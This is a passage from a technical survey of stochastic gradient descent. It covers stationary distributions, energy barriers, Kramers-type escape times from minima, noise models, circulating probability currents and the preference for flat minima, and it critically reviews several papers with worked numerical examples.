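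If the noise has covariance C(x), the integrand becomes ½(γ′ + ∇L)ᵀC⁻¹(γ′ + ∇L), and the cheapest path may favour directions with strong noise. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function*, use the fact that within a basin the quasi-potential φ from the minimum solves

½ ∇φᵀ C ∇φ = ∇L·∇φ.

The first example is the loss x₁² + x₂² on a disc of radius 1, with noise variances μ and 2 − μ in the two directions. The solution is φ = 2x₁²/μ + 2x₂²/(2 − μ). With μ = 1, the barrier to leaving the disc is 2 in every direction. With μ close to 2, the lowest barrier is about 1, because SGD can leave along the noisy axis, although the total noise variance is the same.

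### From costs to energies

Azizian and colleagues treat each connected set of critical points (points where the gradient is zero) as one state. Let Vᵢⱼ be the smallest action of any path from set i to set j, where a path's action measures how unlikely SGD is to follow it. They look at SGD only once every 1/η steps, which gives the noise time to average out, and show that it jumps from i to j with probability about exp(−Vᵢⱼ/η).

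The long-run share of each state follows from a classical formula for Markov chains. A spanning tree pointing to state i has one arrow out of every other state, and following the arrows always leads to i. The share of i is proportional to the sum, over all such trees, of the product of the jump probabilities along the arrows. Each product equals exp(−(sum of costs)/η), so for small η the tree with the lowest total cost outweighs the rest. Its total cost is the energy Eᵢ.

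Suppose three minima A, B and C lie in a row, with losses 0, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss peaks at 0.5 between A and B and at 0.6 between B and C. With uniform Gaussian noise of variance 2, the minimum action needed for a climb equals its height. In the last column, the noise variance is doubled inside A's basin, which halves the action needed to leave A.

| Minimum | Loss | Cheapest tree | Energy, uniform noise | Energy, more noise around A |
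|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | C → B → A | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | A → B ← C | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | A → B → C | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 |

Under uniform noise, the energies differ by exactly as much as the losses, and A has the largest share. With more noise around A, C has the largest share, although A has the lower loss. At η = 0.01, C's share is then about e¹⁵, or 3 million, times A's.

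### The four theorems

The theorems of Azizian and colleagues hold for any stationary distribution of SGD, even if there are several, and for the average fraction of time over a long enough run. For small enough η:

1. The mass near critical set i is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/η), up to a factor between exp(−ε/η) and exp(ε/η). The tolerance ε can be as small as one likes, but a smaller ε may require a smaller η.
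2. For every set of saddle points or local maxima there is a set of minima with exponentially more mass.
3. The mass away from all critical points is at most exp(−c/η) for some positive c.
4. All but an exponentially small part of the mass lies near the set or sets with the lowest energy.

They illustrate the results with 1,000 runs of 20,000 steps on the Himmelblau function, a standard test function with four minima, four saddle points and one local maximum. All four minima have a loss of zero, so this example cannot show how the mass depends on depth.

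For Gaussian noise of variance σ² the energies have a simple form. Reversing a path from i to j changes its cost by the loss term above, so Vᵢⱼ + 2Lᵢ/σ² equals Vⱼᵢ + 2Lⱼ/σ². Call this common value Wᵢⱼ. In a tree pointing to i, every other state has exactly one outgoing arrow. The total cost is therefore the sum of the W's along the tree, minus 2Lⱼ/σ² for every state j other than i. The cheapest choice of W's is the same whichever state the tree points to, and so, up to a constant shared by all states,

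Eᵢ = 2Lᵢ/σ².

The mass is then proportional to exp(−2Lᵢ/(ησ²)), which is the Gibbs factor exp(−Lᵢ/T). (Strictly, the theorems exclude unbounded noise, but Azizian and colleagues prove nearly the same result for Gaussian noise cut off at a large radius.)

Curvature does not appear in this energy. Flat minima still get the extra probability that Laplace's method gives them, but it comes from the prefactor, which the theorems do not determine.

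In a large network this prefactor may not be small compared with the exponential. Halving 50,000 curvatures multiplies the mass by 2^25,000, or about e^17,300. At η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, it would take a loss difference of about 87 for the exponential factor to match that. The limit η → 0 is correct for any fixed number of parameters, but the step size may have to be extremely small before the limit is a good approximation.

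### Two wells with different noise

Flatness can enter the exponent if the noise is stronger in sharp basins. In one dimension we can check this with the density from the Fokker–Planck equation. Writing s(x) for the noise variance, it is

ρ(x) ∝ (1/s(x)) exp(−(2/η) ∫ L′/s dx).

Suppose two parabolic wells, with curvatures 1 and 4, meet at a peak 0.1 above both minima. Let s = ch throughout each well, where h is the well's curvature, and let ηc = 0.02.

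1. Between the top and the bottom of a well, the exponent rises by 2 × 0.1/(ηch) = 10/h. This is 10 for the flat well and 2.5 for the sharp one, which favours the flat well by e^7.5, or about 1,800.
2. The factor 1/s favours the flat well by another factor of 4.
3. The variance of the iterates is ηs/(2h) = ηc/2 = 0.01 in both wells, so the widths of the two clouds add nothing.

The flat well therefore gets about 7,200 times the mass of the sharp one. Integrating the density exactly gives about 7,300. With uniform noise, the ratio would be 2 to 1 at leading order.

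This preference can persist even when the sharp well has a much lower loss. If we deepen the sharp well, the two wells are equally favored only when its depth reaches about 0.46, more than four times that of the flat well. Unlike the determinant factor, the preference gets stronger as η shrinks. In the limit, all the mass is in the well with the higher ratio of depth to curvature.

But the flat well in this example is also wider. A parabola of half-width w has depth ½hw², so the barrier to leaving it is 2 × ½hw²/(ch) = w²/c, which does not depend on its curvature. The difference between the half-widths here, 0.45 and 0.22, accounts for the whole difference in the exponent. Among parabolic wells with noise proportional to curvature, wider basins have the exponential advantage. A flat basin no wider than a sharp one is favoured only by the factor 1/s.

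The assumption about the noise also has to hold all the way to the top of the barrier between the two wells. If s depended only on the loss, the noise would be the same in both wells at any given loss, and the exponents would cancel.

Hu and colleagues constructed a case in which flatness plays no role at all. Their loss has two round wells with the same depth and curvature, and only the balance of the noise between the two directions differs. In one well nearly all the noise lies along a single axis, which halves the cost of leaving, so the other well wins as η goes to zero. They simulated one run from each well. The first run moved to the favoured well, and the second stayed there. (The loss is constant outside the wells, so a true stationary distribution would need an outer wall.)

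### Noise that grows with the loss

For squared error the noise grows with the loss as well as the curvature. Azizian and colleagues first consider noise that is equal in all directions, with a variance σ²(L) that depends on position only through the loss. The energy is then twice an antiderivative of 1/σ²(L). For σ²(L) = a(L + b), with positive constants a and b, it is

Eᵢ = (2/a) log(Lᵢ + b),

again up to a shared constant. A minimum with lower loss still has lower energy. Noise of this kind changes the size of the energy differences but cannot reverse their order.

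Their lemma on flatness follows the noise model of Mori and colleagues, in which the covariance near a minimum is proportional to L times the Hessian. In one dimension, suppose the variance is aLh. Climbing from the minimum's loss Lᵢ to a loss L* then costs

∫ 2L′/(aLh) dx = (2/(ah)) log(L*/Lᵢ).

The difficulty of leaving a minimum is inversely proportional to its curvature but depends on its depth only through a logarithm. If L* is 11 times Lᵢ at one minimum, a minimum with four times the curvature is as hard to leave only if L* is 11⁴, or about 14,600, times its own loss. Azizian and colleagues conclude that flatness affects the relative probabilities of minima more than depth does.

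This comparison fixes the loss at the edge of the region. If we instead fix the distance r to the edge, the loss there is Lᵢ + ½hr², and the action needed to reach the edge cannot exceed r²/(aLᵢ), however flat the minimum is. As in the two-well example, much of a flat minimum's advantage comes from its basin being wider at a given height.

In several dimensions the lemma also requires log L to be a sum of separate functions along the Hessian's eigenvectors. For a quadratic loss with a positive minimum, this is accurate only close to the minimum, where the loss has risen by much less than Lᵢ. The lemma gives a lower bound on the energies of all the other critical sets. Azizian and colleagues combine it with an upper bound on the minimum's own energy, which is low when the noise outside its basin is strong. They show that a minimum can have the lowest energy without being the deepest if the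 noise is weak inside its basin and strong outside.

### Circulating currents

Under uniform noise, the stationary diffusion moves between any two regions equally often in both directions, a property called detailed balance. With other noise, probability can keep circulating while the distribution stays the same, like water in a stirred cup.

The flow of probability is

J = −ρ∇L − (η/2) ∇·(Cρ).

When a density is stationary, the flow into every region equals the flow out, but J can still be nonzero. For a quadratic loss and a constant, invertible C, J is zero exactly when CH = HC, meaning that the noise and the loss have the same principal axes. Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others therefore doesn't necessarily cause a current. In particular, C = cH causes no current around a quadratic minimum.

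The loss L = ½x₁² + 2x₂² produces a current when the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and correlation ½. Solving the covariance equation and inserting the resulting Gaussian density into J shows that probability circulates on ellipses, with a period of about 9.6/η steps. At η = 0.01 the period is about 960 steps, but the iterates' correlation with their earlier positions decays over about 100, so a single run looks like ordinary jitter with a slight tendency to turn one way.

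Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, made the much stronger claim that the most likely trajectories of SGD in deep networks are closed loops, and that unequal noise makes SGD favour the minima of an implicit potential Φ over those of L. They define Φ as −(η/(2B)) log ρ, so its minima are by definition at the peaks of the density ρ. The substantive claim is that Φ differs from L unless the noise is uniform. In small networks on MNIST and CIFAR images, they found that the rank of the noise covariance was only 0.3 to 2 per cent of its dimension.

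Their derivation assumes that the circulating part of the velocity has zero divergence, which means that the current follows surfaces of equal probability. This assumption is correct when the gradient is linear, but Kwon and Ao (2011), in *Nonequilibrium Steady State Driven by a Nonlinear Drift Force*, had already found that with a nonlinear force the current leaves these surfaces and circulates around centres away from the point of highest probability.

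Chaudhari and Soatto's example of loops around a saddle point has another problem. They keep the noise uniform and add a rotating term directly to the "gradient". The resulting vector field has non-zero curl, so it is not the gradient of any loss.

They also looked for loops in a small network trained for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) on MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The frequency spectrum of the weight changes showed slow components, and the weights stayed correlated over long periods. These results rule out pure Brownian motion, but they are weak evidence for loops, because a weight in a direction of low curvature also stays correlated for a long time even without circulation.

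A better test is to compare the forward trajectory with the time-reversed one. Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, use the signed area that a trajectory sweeps out in the plane of two parameters. The average area grows in proportion to time if there is a net circulation, and otherwise stays at zero because clockwise and anticlockwise parts cancel. They also define an entropy production q for each trajectory, which measures how far it goes with the current. Theory predicts that trajectories with entropy production q are e^q times as common as those with −q, so about 20 times as common for q = 3. Their experiments with a regression network and with MNIST classification agreed with this relation. They also found that the stationary distribution changes considerably if every example has to appear once per epoch, instead of each minibatch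 being drawn independently.

Currents can accompany a stronger preference for flatness. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (Yang, Tang and Tu, 2022) studies a valley with loss ½λ(x)y², where every point on the floor y = 0 is a minimum. The noise variance across the valley is κ times the variance along it. If motion across the valley is much faster than motion along it, the probability mass per unit length of the floor is proportional to λ(x)^(−κ/2). For κ = 1, this is the determinant factor. A fourfold difference in curvature then changes the mass per unit length by a factor of 2, compared with 1,024 for κ = 10.

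From their density one can also calculate the current along the valley. It is a positive constant times

(κ − 1) λ′(x) (⟨y²⟩ − y²) ρ,

where ⟨y²⟩ is the average squared distance from the floor at that x. Near the floor, probability flows towards the sharper end. High on the walls, where the gradient has a stronger component along the valley, it flows towards the flatter end. The two flows cancel on average, and both vanish for κ = 1.

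In a second model, Yang and colleagues tilted the floor slightly, so that the lowest point was sharper than its surroundings. Above a threshold in noise strength, SGD settled around a flatter place with higher loss. They solved the Fokker–Planck equation numerically and found persistent cycles around this place, which they consider crucial for its stability. Below the threshold, the cycles were around the sharper minimum instead, so cycles alone do not imply a preference for flatness.

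Other papers use the comparison with thermodynamics more broadly. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD minimises the expected training loss minus an effective temperature times the entropy of the weights, with a temperature that rises with the step size. This is exact for the diffusion with uniform noise, but a single temperature cannot capture noise whose strength varies with direction. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) emphasises currents that persist after the training loss has stabilised. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) derives a force towards trajectories with low entropy production, but low entropy production does not imply flatness. By the definition of Adhikari and colleagues, the diffusion produces no entropy at a quadratic minimum with C = cH, however sharp the minimum is.

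The tree formula for the energies does not assume detailed balance, so the theorems of Azizian and colleagues also cover noise that causes currents. But the costs are then hard to calculate, because the most likely path uphill no longer has to retrace the path downhill.

### Whether the assumptions fit neural networks

The theorems require noise in every direction at every point. Minibatch noise in a network with more parameters than training examples never satisfies this, because its covariance has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, where n is the number of examples. Azizian and colleagues give training with a penalty on large weights as an example that fits their framework. The penalty does make the loss grow at large weights, as the theorems require, but it adds no noise, so some directions in such a network still have none.

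Interpolation violates the assumption more seriously. In the formula for noise proportional to the loss, the energy barrier to leaving a minimum goes to infinity as Lᵢ goes to zero. An iterate that reaches an interpolating minimum stays there, and comparing energies cannot determine which such minimum it reaches.

All transition costs must also be finite. For the loss (x² − 1)²/4 with shocks of ±0.3 and small η, the slope between the wells is too steep for any sequence of shocks to carry SGD from one to the other. Each well then has its own stationary distribution, and the starting point determines which one describes the run.

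The theorems also assume that the critical points form finitely many connected sets. This condition is mild for smooth losses and allows manifolds of minima, but a whole connected manifold counts as one set with one energy. If the good solutions of a network form a single connected manifold, the theorems can show that SGD ends up near it but cannot rank its flat and sharp parts. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that real networks are close to this case, with low-loss regions that connect without barriers.

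### Waiting for the long run

Even if all the assumptions hold, the energies describe training only if the run is long enough. With two basins, the shares approach their long-run values at the rate of the easier crossing, so SGD needs enough time to leave the *less* favoured basin. In the two-well example, the main factor in this time is exp(0.05/(ηc)):

| ηc | Mass of flat well ÷ mass of sharp well | Exponential factor in the time to leave the sharp well |
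|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 × 10³ | 12 |
| 0.01 | 1 × 10⁷ | 150 |
| 0.005 | 4 × 10¹³ | 22,000 |
| 0.002 | 1.5 × 10³³ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

At ηc = 0.02, the stationary distribution already strongly favors the flat well, and SGD can reach that distribution quickly. At ηc = 0.002, it favors the flat well overwhelmingly, but a run that starts in the sharp well will probably end there. So the objection that SGD never has time to reach its stationary distribution is strongest for small steps, where the theorems are also most accurate.

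With more basins, one that is hard to escape can dominate the average waiting time, even if SGD rarely enters it. In the earlier example with minima A, B and C under uniform noise, suppose SGD starts at B with η = 0.02. Ignoring subexponential factors, it reaches A after about e¹⁰, or 22,000, steps in most runs. But in roughly 0.7 per cent of runs it falls into C first and then needs about e²⁵, or 7 × 10¹⁰, steps to get out. These rare runs raise the average to about 5 × 10⁸ steps.

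In 2025 Azizian and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for general losses. The average time to reach a global minimum lies between exp((E − ε)/η) and exp((E + ε)/η), where E depends on the starting point. The lower bound also requires the loss to pull strongly enough towards the global minimum. For a start at a local minimum, E is the difference between two costs. The first is the lowest total cost of a set of arrows that leads every state to a global minimum. The second is the lowest total cost of a set with one arrow fewer in which the starting state never reaches a global minimum. In the example, the tree C → B → A has cost 0.7 and the single arrow B → C has cost 0.3, so E = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which gives the average of e²⁰ steps.

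They also show that E is zero for every starting point exactly when all local minima are global. In that case, the average time to reach some global minimum grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η. They cite proofs that some networks have such losses under certain conditions. But if the global minima form several separate sets, SGD can still take exponentially long to cross from a sharp one to a flat one.

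## How long SGD takes to leave a minimum

A long-run preference for flat minima matters in training only if SGD can leave sharp minima before the run ends. Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. The time grows exponentially in 1/η if the noise has to carry the iterates over a barrier, but ten steps can be enough if the minimum is too sharp for the step size and batch size. There is evidence that networks move between valleys mostly early in training, while the barriers are still low.

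### The Kramers formula

Suppose the noise is uniform, with temperature T = ησ²/2, and the easiest way out of the basin of minimum a leads over a saddle point b. Let ΔL be the difference in loss between them, and let h_b be the one negative curvature at b, which points along the way out. At low temperature the mean escape time of the diffusion is

τ ≈ (2π/|h_b|) √(|det H_b| / det H_a) exp(ΔL/T).

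Kramers published this kind of formula in 1940 for particles escaping from an energy well. Dividing τ by η converts it into SGD steps.

The exponential is the main factor. It reflects how rarely the noise carries the iterates all the way up the barrier against the gradient. The factor 1/|h_b| is larger when the top of the barrier is flat, because the iterates then linger there and often fall back. The square root is larger when the basin is wide relative to the pass. In a wide basin (small det H_a) the iterates are less often near the exit, and they are less likely to reach a narrow pass (large curvatures across the path).

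For the double well L = (x² − 1)²/4 with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the formula gives about (4.4/η) exp(0.5/η) steps to leave a minimum. This is 6,600 steps at η = 0.1, 2 million at η = 0.05 and 1.6 × 10¹³ at η = 0.02.

The exponential growth holds for SGD itself, not just for its diffusion approximation, as the bounds of Azizian and colleagues showed. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) adds the case of unbounded Gaussian noise, where the expected time to leave a neighbourhood of a spurious local minimum with a fixed step size η is at least exponential in 1/η. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) concludes from the same scaling that noise is a "costly and indirect" way to escape a bad basin, and that a loss without bad basins is preferable.

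Under uniform noise, flatness affects the escape time only through the factors in front of the exponential, but these can still be large. If two minima share a saddle and a barrier height, and one has half the curvature of the other in each of 100 directions, SGD stays in the flatter one 2⁵⁰ times as long. Laplace's method gives the same ratio for their long-run shares.

### Noise that follows the curvature

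Xie and colleagues replaced uniform noise with C ≈ H/B, the approximation for log-likelihood losses. The temperature along the escape direction is then ηh_a/(2B) near the minimum, where h_a is the curvature in that direction, so a sharper minimum is hotter. Near the saddle they use η|h_b|/(2B). They split the climb at the point where the loss has risen by a fraction s of ΔL, and apply the first temperature below that point and the second above it. The result is

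τ = (2π/|h_b|) exp[(2BΔL/η) (s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b|)].

The determinants no longer appear because noise proportional to the curvature spreads the iterates equally widely in every direction. The curvature h_a is now in the exponent, which is why Xie and colleagues describe the preference for flat minima as exponential. In this theory, "sharp" refers to the curvature along the escape path, not to the trace or determinant of the Hessian. The exponent is also proportional to B/η, so at a fixed step size the escape time grows exponentially with batch size.

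How strongly SGD prefers flat minima depends on s, which the theory does not specify. With 2BΔL/η = 10 and |h_b| = 1, SGD takes about 2 times as long to leave a minimum with h_a = 1 as one with h_a = 4 if s = 0.1, 43 times as long if s = 0.5, and 850 times as long if s = 0.9. The two-well calculation in the previous section corresponds to s = 1, because the noise there was proportional to the well's curvature all the way to the top.

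Taking the noise only from the two ends of the path has a deeper problem. The curvature along the path is positive at the minimum and negative at the saddle, so it is zero somewhere in between. If C = |H|/B held there too, the noise along the path would vanish at a point where the gradient still pushes SGD back toward the minimum, and the diffusion could never get past it. The finite escape time therefore comes from ignoring the noise model between the two ends. Real minibatch noise need not vanish at such a point, but then the noise at the two ends does not determine the exponent.

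The derivation also assumes quasi-equilibrium, meaning that the iterates have already settled into their stationary distribution within the basin and only a little probability leaks out. This assumption fails if SGD leaves a basin before reaching this distribution. Finally, the barrier must be high compared with the temperature. Xie and colleagues suggest a ratio of at least 6, which for η = 0.01 and B = 128 means that ΔL/h_a must exceed 0.00023.

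### What the escape experiments tested

Xie and colleagues measured escape times in 100 runs per setting. Their first test used the Styblinski–Tang function in 10 dimensions,

f(x) = ½ Σᵢ (xᵢ⁴ − 16xᵢ² + 5xᵢ),

which has two minima per coordinate. Each training example shifts the function by a random Gaussian vector. The runs started with every coordinate at −2.90, a minimum of f, and ended when a coordinate passed 0.157, the top of the barrier. The logarithm of the escape rate was linear in 1/sharpness, in B and in 1/η, with correlations above 0.99.

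However, the set-up is slightly wrong. Averaging over Gaussian shifts of variance 1 changes the term −16xᵢ² to −10xᵢ². This moves the minimum of the average loss to about −2.35 and the top of the barrier to 0.25, and halves the barrier's height. The linear relations could still hold, but the runs did not start at the minimum.

The second test used networks with one hidden layer of 10 units, first trained for 200 to 1,000 epochs on four small data sets. The sharpness test used a batch size of 1 and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.015 across the data sets, and the batch-size test used step sizes from 0.01 to 0.6. All three linear relations appeared again, for escapes that took between 50 and 100,000 steps. But the locations of these networks' saddles were unknown, so "escape" meant that some parameter had moved by more than 0.05 from its starting value, which can happen without the run leaving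 the basin.

The sharpness test is weaker evidence than it looks, because it mostly repeats the step-size test instead of comparing a flat and a sharp minimum of the same loss. To vary the sharpness, Xie and colleagues replaced the loss f(x) with f(√k x), which multiplies every curvature by k. If z = √k x, the minibatch gradient with respect to x is √k times the gradient of f at z, so each update moves z by −ηk times that gradient. SGD with step size η on the rescaled loss therefore makes the same moves as SGD with step size ηk on the original, apart from the change of units. If the boundary shrinks along with the landscape, a log escape time that is linear in 1/η must also be linear in 1/k, whatever the relation between C and H.

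The same rescaling explains why gradient descent with injected uniform noise seemed to favour flat minima only "polynomially", with an escape rate proportional to k. The rescaling multiplies the curvatures at both the minimum and the saddle by k, so the two determinants in the Kramers formula largely cancel. If only the minimum became sharper by a factor of k in all d directions, the escape rate would increase by a factor of k^(d/2).

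### Noise proportional to the loss

For squared error the noise also grows with the loss. Mori and colleagues use C = (2L/B)H, with H fixed at its value at the minimum, so the noise does not vanish halfway up. They then measure time with a clock that runs at a speed proportional to the current loss. On this clock the noise has constant strength and the gradient of L becomes the gradient of log L. A climb from loss L_a to loss L_b thus has height log(L_b/L_a), and the mean escape time is approximately

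(2π/√(h_a|h_b|)) (L_b/L_a)^(B/(ηh_a) + 1 − n/2).

Here n is the effective dimension, the number of curvatures at the minimum that are not close to zero.

As in the earlier results for noise of this kind, the escape time depends on the ratio of the losses, not their difference. Suppose B/(ηh_a) = 10 and ignore the rest of the exponent. Climbing from a loss of 0.1 to 0.11 multiplies the escape time by about 2.6, while climbing the same height from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies it by about 1,000. Formulas with a fixed noise strength also fail to predict that SGD never leaves a minimum with zero loss.

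"Power law" refers to the dependence on the loss ratio. The exponent contains the step size, so for a given ratio the escape time is still exponential in 1/η, and a smaller h_a still makes it exponentially longer.

The term n/2 arises because the noise is stronger at the pass than at the minimum. The iterates spread √(L_b/L_a) times as widely at the pass in each direction across the path, which makes the pass easier to find. Mori and colleagues infer that a minimum is unstable if n exceeds 2(B/(ηh_a) + 1), and therefore that SGD favours minima with few sharp directions. If the n curvatures are equal, the power-law density around a quadratic minimum also stops having finite total mass at this threshold. However, their inference is an extrapolation, because they derived the escape formula for η/B going to zero, where the threshold goes to infinity. Their proof also relies on the same splitting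 of log L into separate functions as the flatness lemma in the previous section.

They tested the formula in a setting without barriers by timing how long the loss takes to exceed a chosen multiple of its minimum. In linear regression with 10,000 random examples, B = 1 and η = 0.1, the average time over 100 runs followed the predicted power law, including its dependence on the number of parameters.

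They repeated this with a network of 7,861 parameters that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd. After 100,000 steps of training, its loss was stable at about 0.035. They then continued training with B = 10 and several step sizes, and again found power laws. The largest curvature was 95.6. The exponents matched the theory for n = 9, a value they chose to fit. Counting the large eigenvalues suggests about 10, and a formula based on their relative sizes gives 12.7, which would lower the exponent by almost 2. The experiment is good evidence that large fluctuations of the loss follow a power law in this network, but it doesn't involve crossing from one basin to another.

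With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the noise variance was roughly proportional to the loss in the middle of training, but to the square of the loss once the loss was small. So the logarithmic barrier may not describe the end of training with cross-entropy.

### Exit times without a stationary distribution

Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-stationary Regime*, object that a large network may never reach even a local equilibrium. They start SGD at the minimum and bound the mean time until it first leaves a surrounding region D, using the quasi-potential. This removes the quasi-equilibrium assumption and the straight escape path. They keep a quadratic loss in D and Gaussian noise with C = H/B, and obtain an exit time of about

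exp(2BΔL / (η√h_max)),

where h_max is the largest curvature and ΔL is the lowest loss on the boundary minus the loss at the minimum.

The square root seems to be a mistake. The paper's action for a path weights velocities by the inverse square root of the noise covariance, but the standard action uses the inverse. With the standard action, the problem has an exact solution. The quasi-potential is the squared distance from the minimum, so the exit time grows like exp(Br²/η), where r is the distance from the minimum to the nearest point of the boundary.

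If the boundary is a contour of the loss, that nearest point lies in the sharpest direction, with r² = 2ΔL/h_max. The exponent is then 2BΔL/(ηh_max), which is the formula of Xie and colleagues with s = 1 and the largest curvature in place of h_a. If the boundary is a box of fixed size, curvature does not affect the exponent, as with the parabolic wells in the previous section.

Their theorem also allows an error in the exponent of up to a constant times the difference √h_max − √h_min. This error does not shrink with the step size, and in a network with almost flat directions it can be larger than the main term.

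Ibayashi and Imaizumi trained a network with 5,000 hidden units by full gradient descent for 1,000 epochs, then timed 100 exits under SGD for each setting. They report that the exit time is exponential in h_max^(−1/2), 1/η, B and ΔL. They varied sharpness by the same rescaling as Xie and colleagues, and over a modest range a straight line in h_max^(−1/2) looks much like one in 1/h_max. They varied depth by multiplying the loss by a constant. For plain SGD this is the same as multiplying the step size by that constant, so SGD should leave deeper minima faster, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that it took longer.

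### Escape by a few large shocks

All these exponents apply when SGD leaves a minimum through many small shocks. With heavy-tailed noise, it can leave in a few large jumps. *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2026) bases the exit time on J, the smallest number of jumps that can carry the iterate out of a region when no jump may exceed a fixed length. According to *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025), the exit rate then scales as η^(J(α − 1) + 1), where α > 1 is the tail index of the noise.

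One can see where the exponent comes from:

1. A shock moves the iterate by a fixed distance only if its size is about 1/η, which has probability of order η^α per step.
2. The gradient needs about 1/η steps to undo a jump. The chance of a large shock in that period is of order η^(α−1), and the chance of J of them is of order η^(J(α−1)).
3. Since each period lasts 1/η steps, leaving takes about η^(−J(α−1)−1) steps.

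For α = 1.5 and η = 0.01, the exit time is 1,000 steps if one jump is enough and 100,000 if SGD needs three. But minibatch shocks from a finite data set have a maximum size, so as η shrinks, the number of jumps needed grows like 1/η and the exponential law applies again.

### Minima that cannot hold SGD

Wu and colleagues argue that barrier-crossing theories cannot explain how quickly SGD leaves some minima in practice. They attribute the escape to feedback between the noise and the loss, which does not require crossing a barrier. Near a minimum that fits every example, the noise variance is proportional to the loss, so a small disturbance that raises the loss also strengthens the noise, which raises the loss further. The minimum is unstable if this feedback outweighs the pull of the gradient.

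They prove that for squared error, with the model linearised around the minimum,

E[L(x(k))] ≥ γᵏ E[L(x(0))], where γ = η²μ₀‖H‖²/B.

The norm ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures, and μ₀ is a lower bound on μ, which measures how well the noise aligns with the curvature. If γ exceeds 1, the average loss rises from ε to order 1 within about log(1/ε)/log γ steps. For γ = 2 and a starting loss of one millionth, this takes about 20 steps.

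It is essential that the noise depends on the loss. Wu and colleagues also show that if the noise has bounded strength and gradient descent is stable, the average loss grows at most linearly, by O(η²) per step.

In their experiments, they ran full gradient descent until it had nearly converged, then switched to SGD with the same step size. The minimum was stable without noise, so only noise could drive the iterates out. In 200 runs for each of several small models, SGD reached a high loss within ten steps. It also left the minimum exponentially fast when training VGG-19 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The growth continued well beyond the region where the linearised model applies, and the theorem does not explain this.

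The theorem concerns the average loss, which a few runs can dominate. If each step multiplied the loss by 3 or by 0.1 with equal probability, the average loss would grow by 55 per cent per step, while the loss in a typical run would shrink by almost half. The plotted runs are therefore an important complement to the proof, because they show how the loss changes in individual runs.

SGD leaves a stable minimum with persistent noise only after a rare sequence of shocks carries it over the barrier, so the exponential formulas apply there. At a minimum that fits all the data, SGD leaves within a few steps if the minimum is unstable, and can settle there for good if it is stable. The fast escapes come from instability, so they don't show that SGD crosses barriers quickly.

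### Moving between valleys before they freeze

Escape formulas take the landscape around a minimum as given, but during training the iterates keep moving into new surroundings. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies when a network settles into its final valley. Its team includes all three researchers who wrote the 2022 work on valleys with a sloping floor.

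They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST with η = 0.05 and B = 50. At many checkpoints, they copied the network and trained the copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, the copy descends to the bottom of the valley it is in, so its endpoint identifies the valley that SGD occupied at that checkpoint. They measured flatness by the inverse geometric mean of the ten largest curvatures, which resembles the determinant restricted to the sharpest directions.

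Copies of the network made early and then trained without noise ended at sharper solutions with a higher test loss than later copies did. Flatness also increased during the noiseless training. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this increase to the network's ability to shift weight between layers without changing its predictions. They argue that this affects all copies similarly and so cannot explain the differences between them.

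Two endpoints were assigned to the same valley if they misclassified similar sets of test images. Similarity is the number of images both get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong. The freezing time is the earliest checkpoint after which all endpoints are similar. In most settings, the network had frozen by the time it reached perfect accuracy on the training set. Over 20 runs, endpoints became flatter until about the freezing time and changed much less afterwards.

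They then varied the step size from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting from the same initial weights. A higher ratio η/B went with

- later freezing, measured as η times the number of steps;
- final solutions that lay further apart;
- flatter final solutions on average.

Test accuracy hardly varied. The best of the 20 runs was somewhat better under strong noise, but a wider spread of outcomes can improve the best result without improving the average.

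A model with two parameters reproduces the pattern. One parameter, y, measures progress in training. Along the other, the loss has two parabolic valleys of equal depth, one flatter than the other, with a ridge between them. As y grows, both valleys flatten and move apart, and the ridge rises. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. Yang and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations per setting, starting half in each valley. With a larger step size or stronger noise, the last crossing between valleys came later and more runs ended in the flatter valley.

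The exponent in the time to leave a valley is w²/(2Δ), where w is the distance from the valley floor to the ridge and Δ is the step size times the noise strength. The flatter valley is also wider, and its w² is larger by a factor γ > 1 (unrelated to the growth factor above). At a fixed γ, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley. If the two exponents differ by 6, the flatter valley is favoured by a factor of about 400. Doubling the noise strength halves that difference and reduces the factor to about 20.

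But y is not fixed. Suppose crossings effectively stop once leaving the sharp valley takes N times some basic unit of time. At that moment, the exponent for the sharp valley is log N, however strong the noise is, and the exponent for the flat valley is γ log N, so the odds in favour of the flat valley are roughly N^(γ−1). Stronger noise only delays this moment until y is larger and the valleys are further apart.

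In this rough version, the noise strength cancels out. In Yang and colleagues' more careful formula, N grows like √Δ, so the odds grow like Δ^((γ−1)/2). For γ = 2, doubling the noise improves the odds by a factor of only 1.4. Their formula also treats reaching the ridge as crossing it. Under uniform noise, this gives odds of γ, whereas the Gibbs distribution gives √γ, but the exponential part is unaffected.

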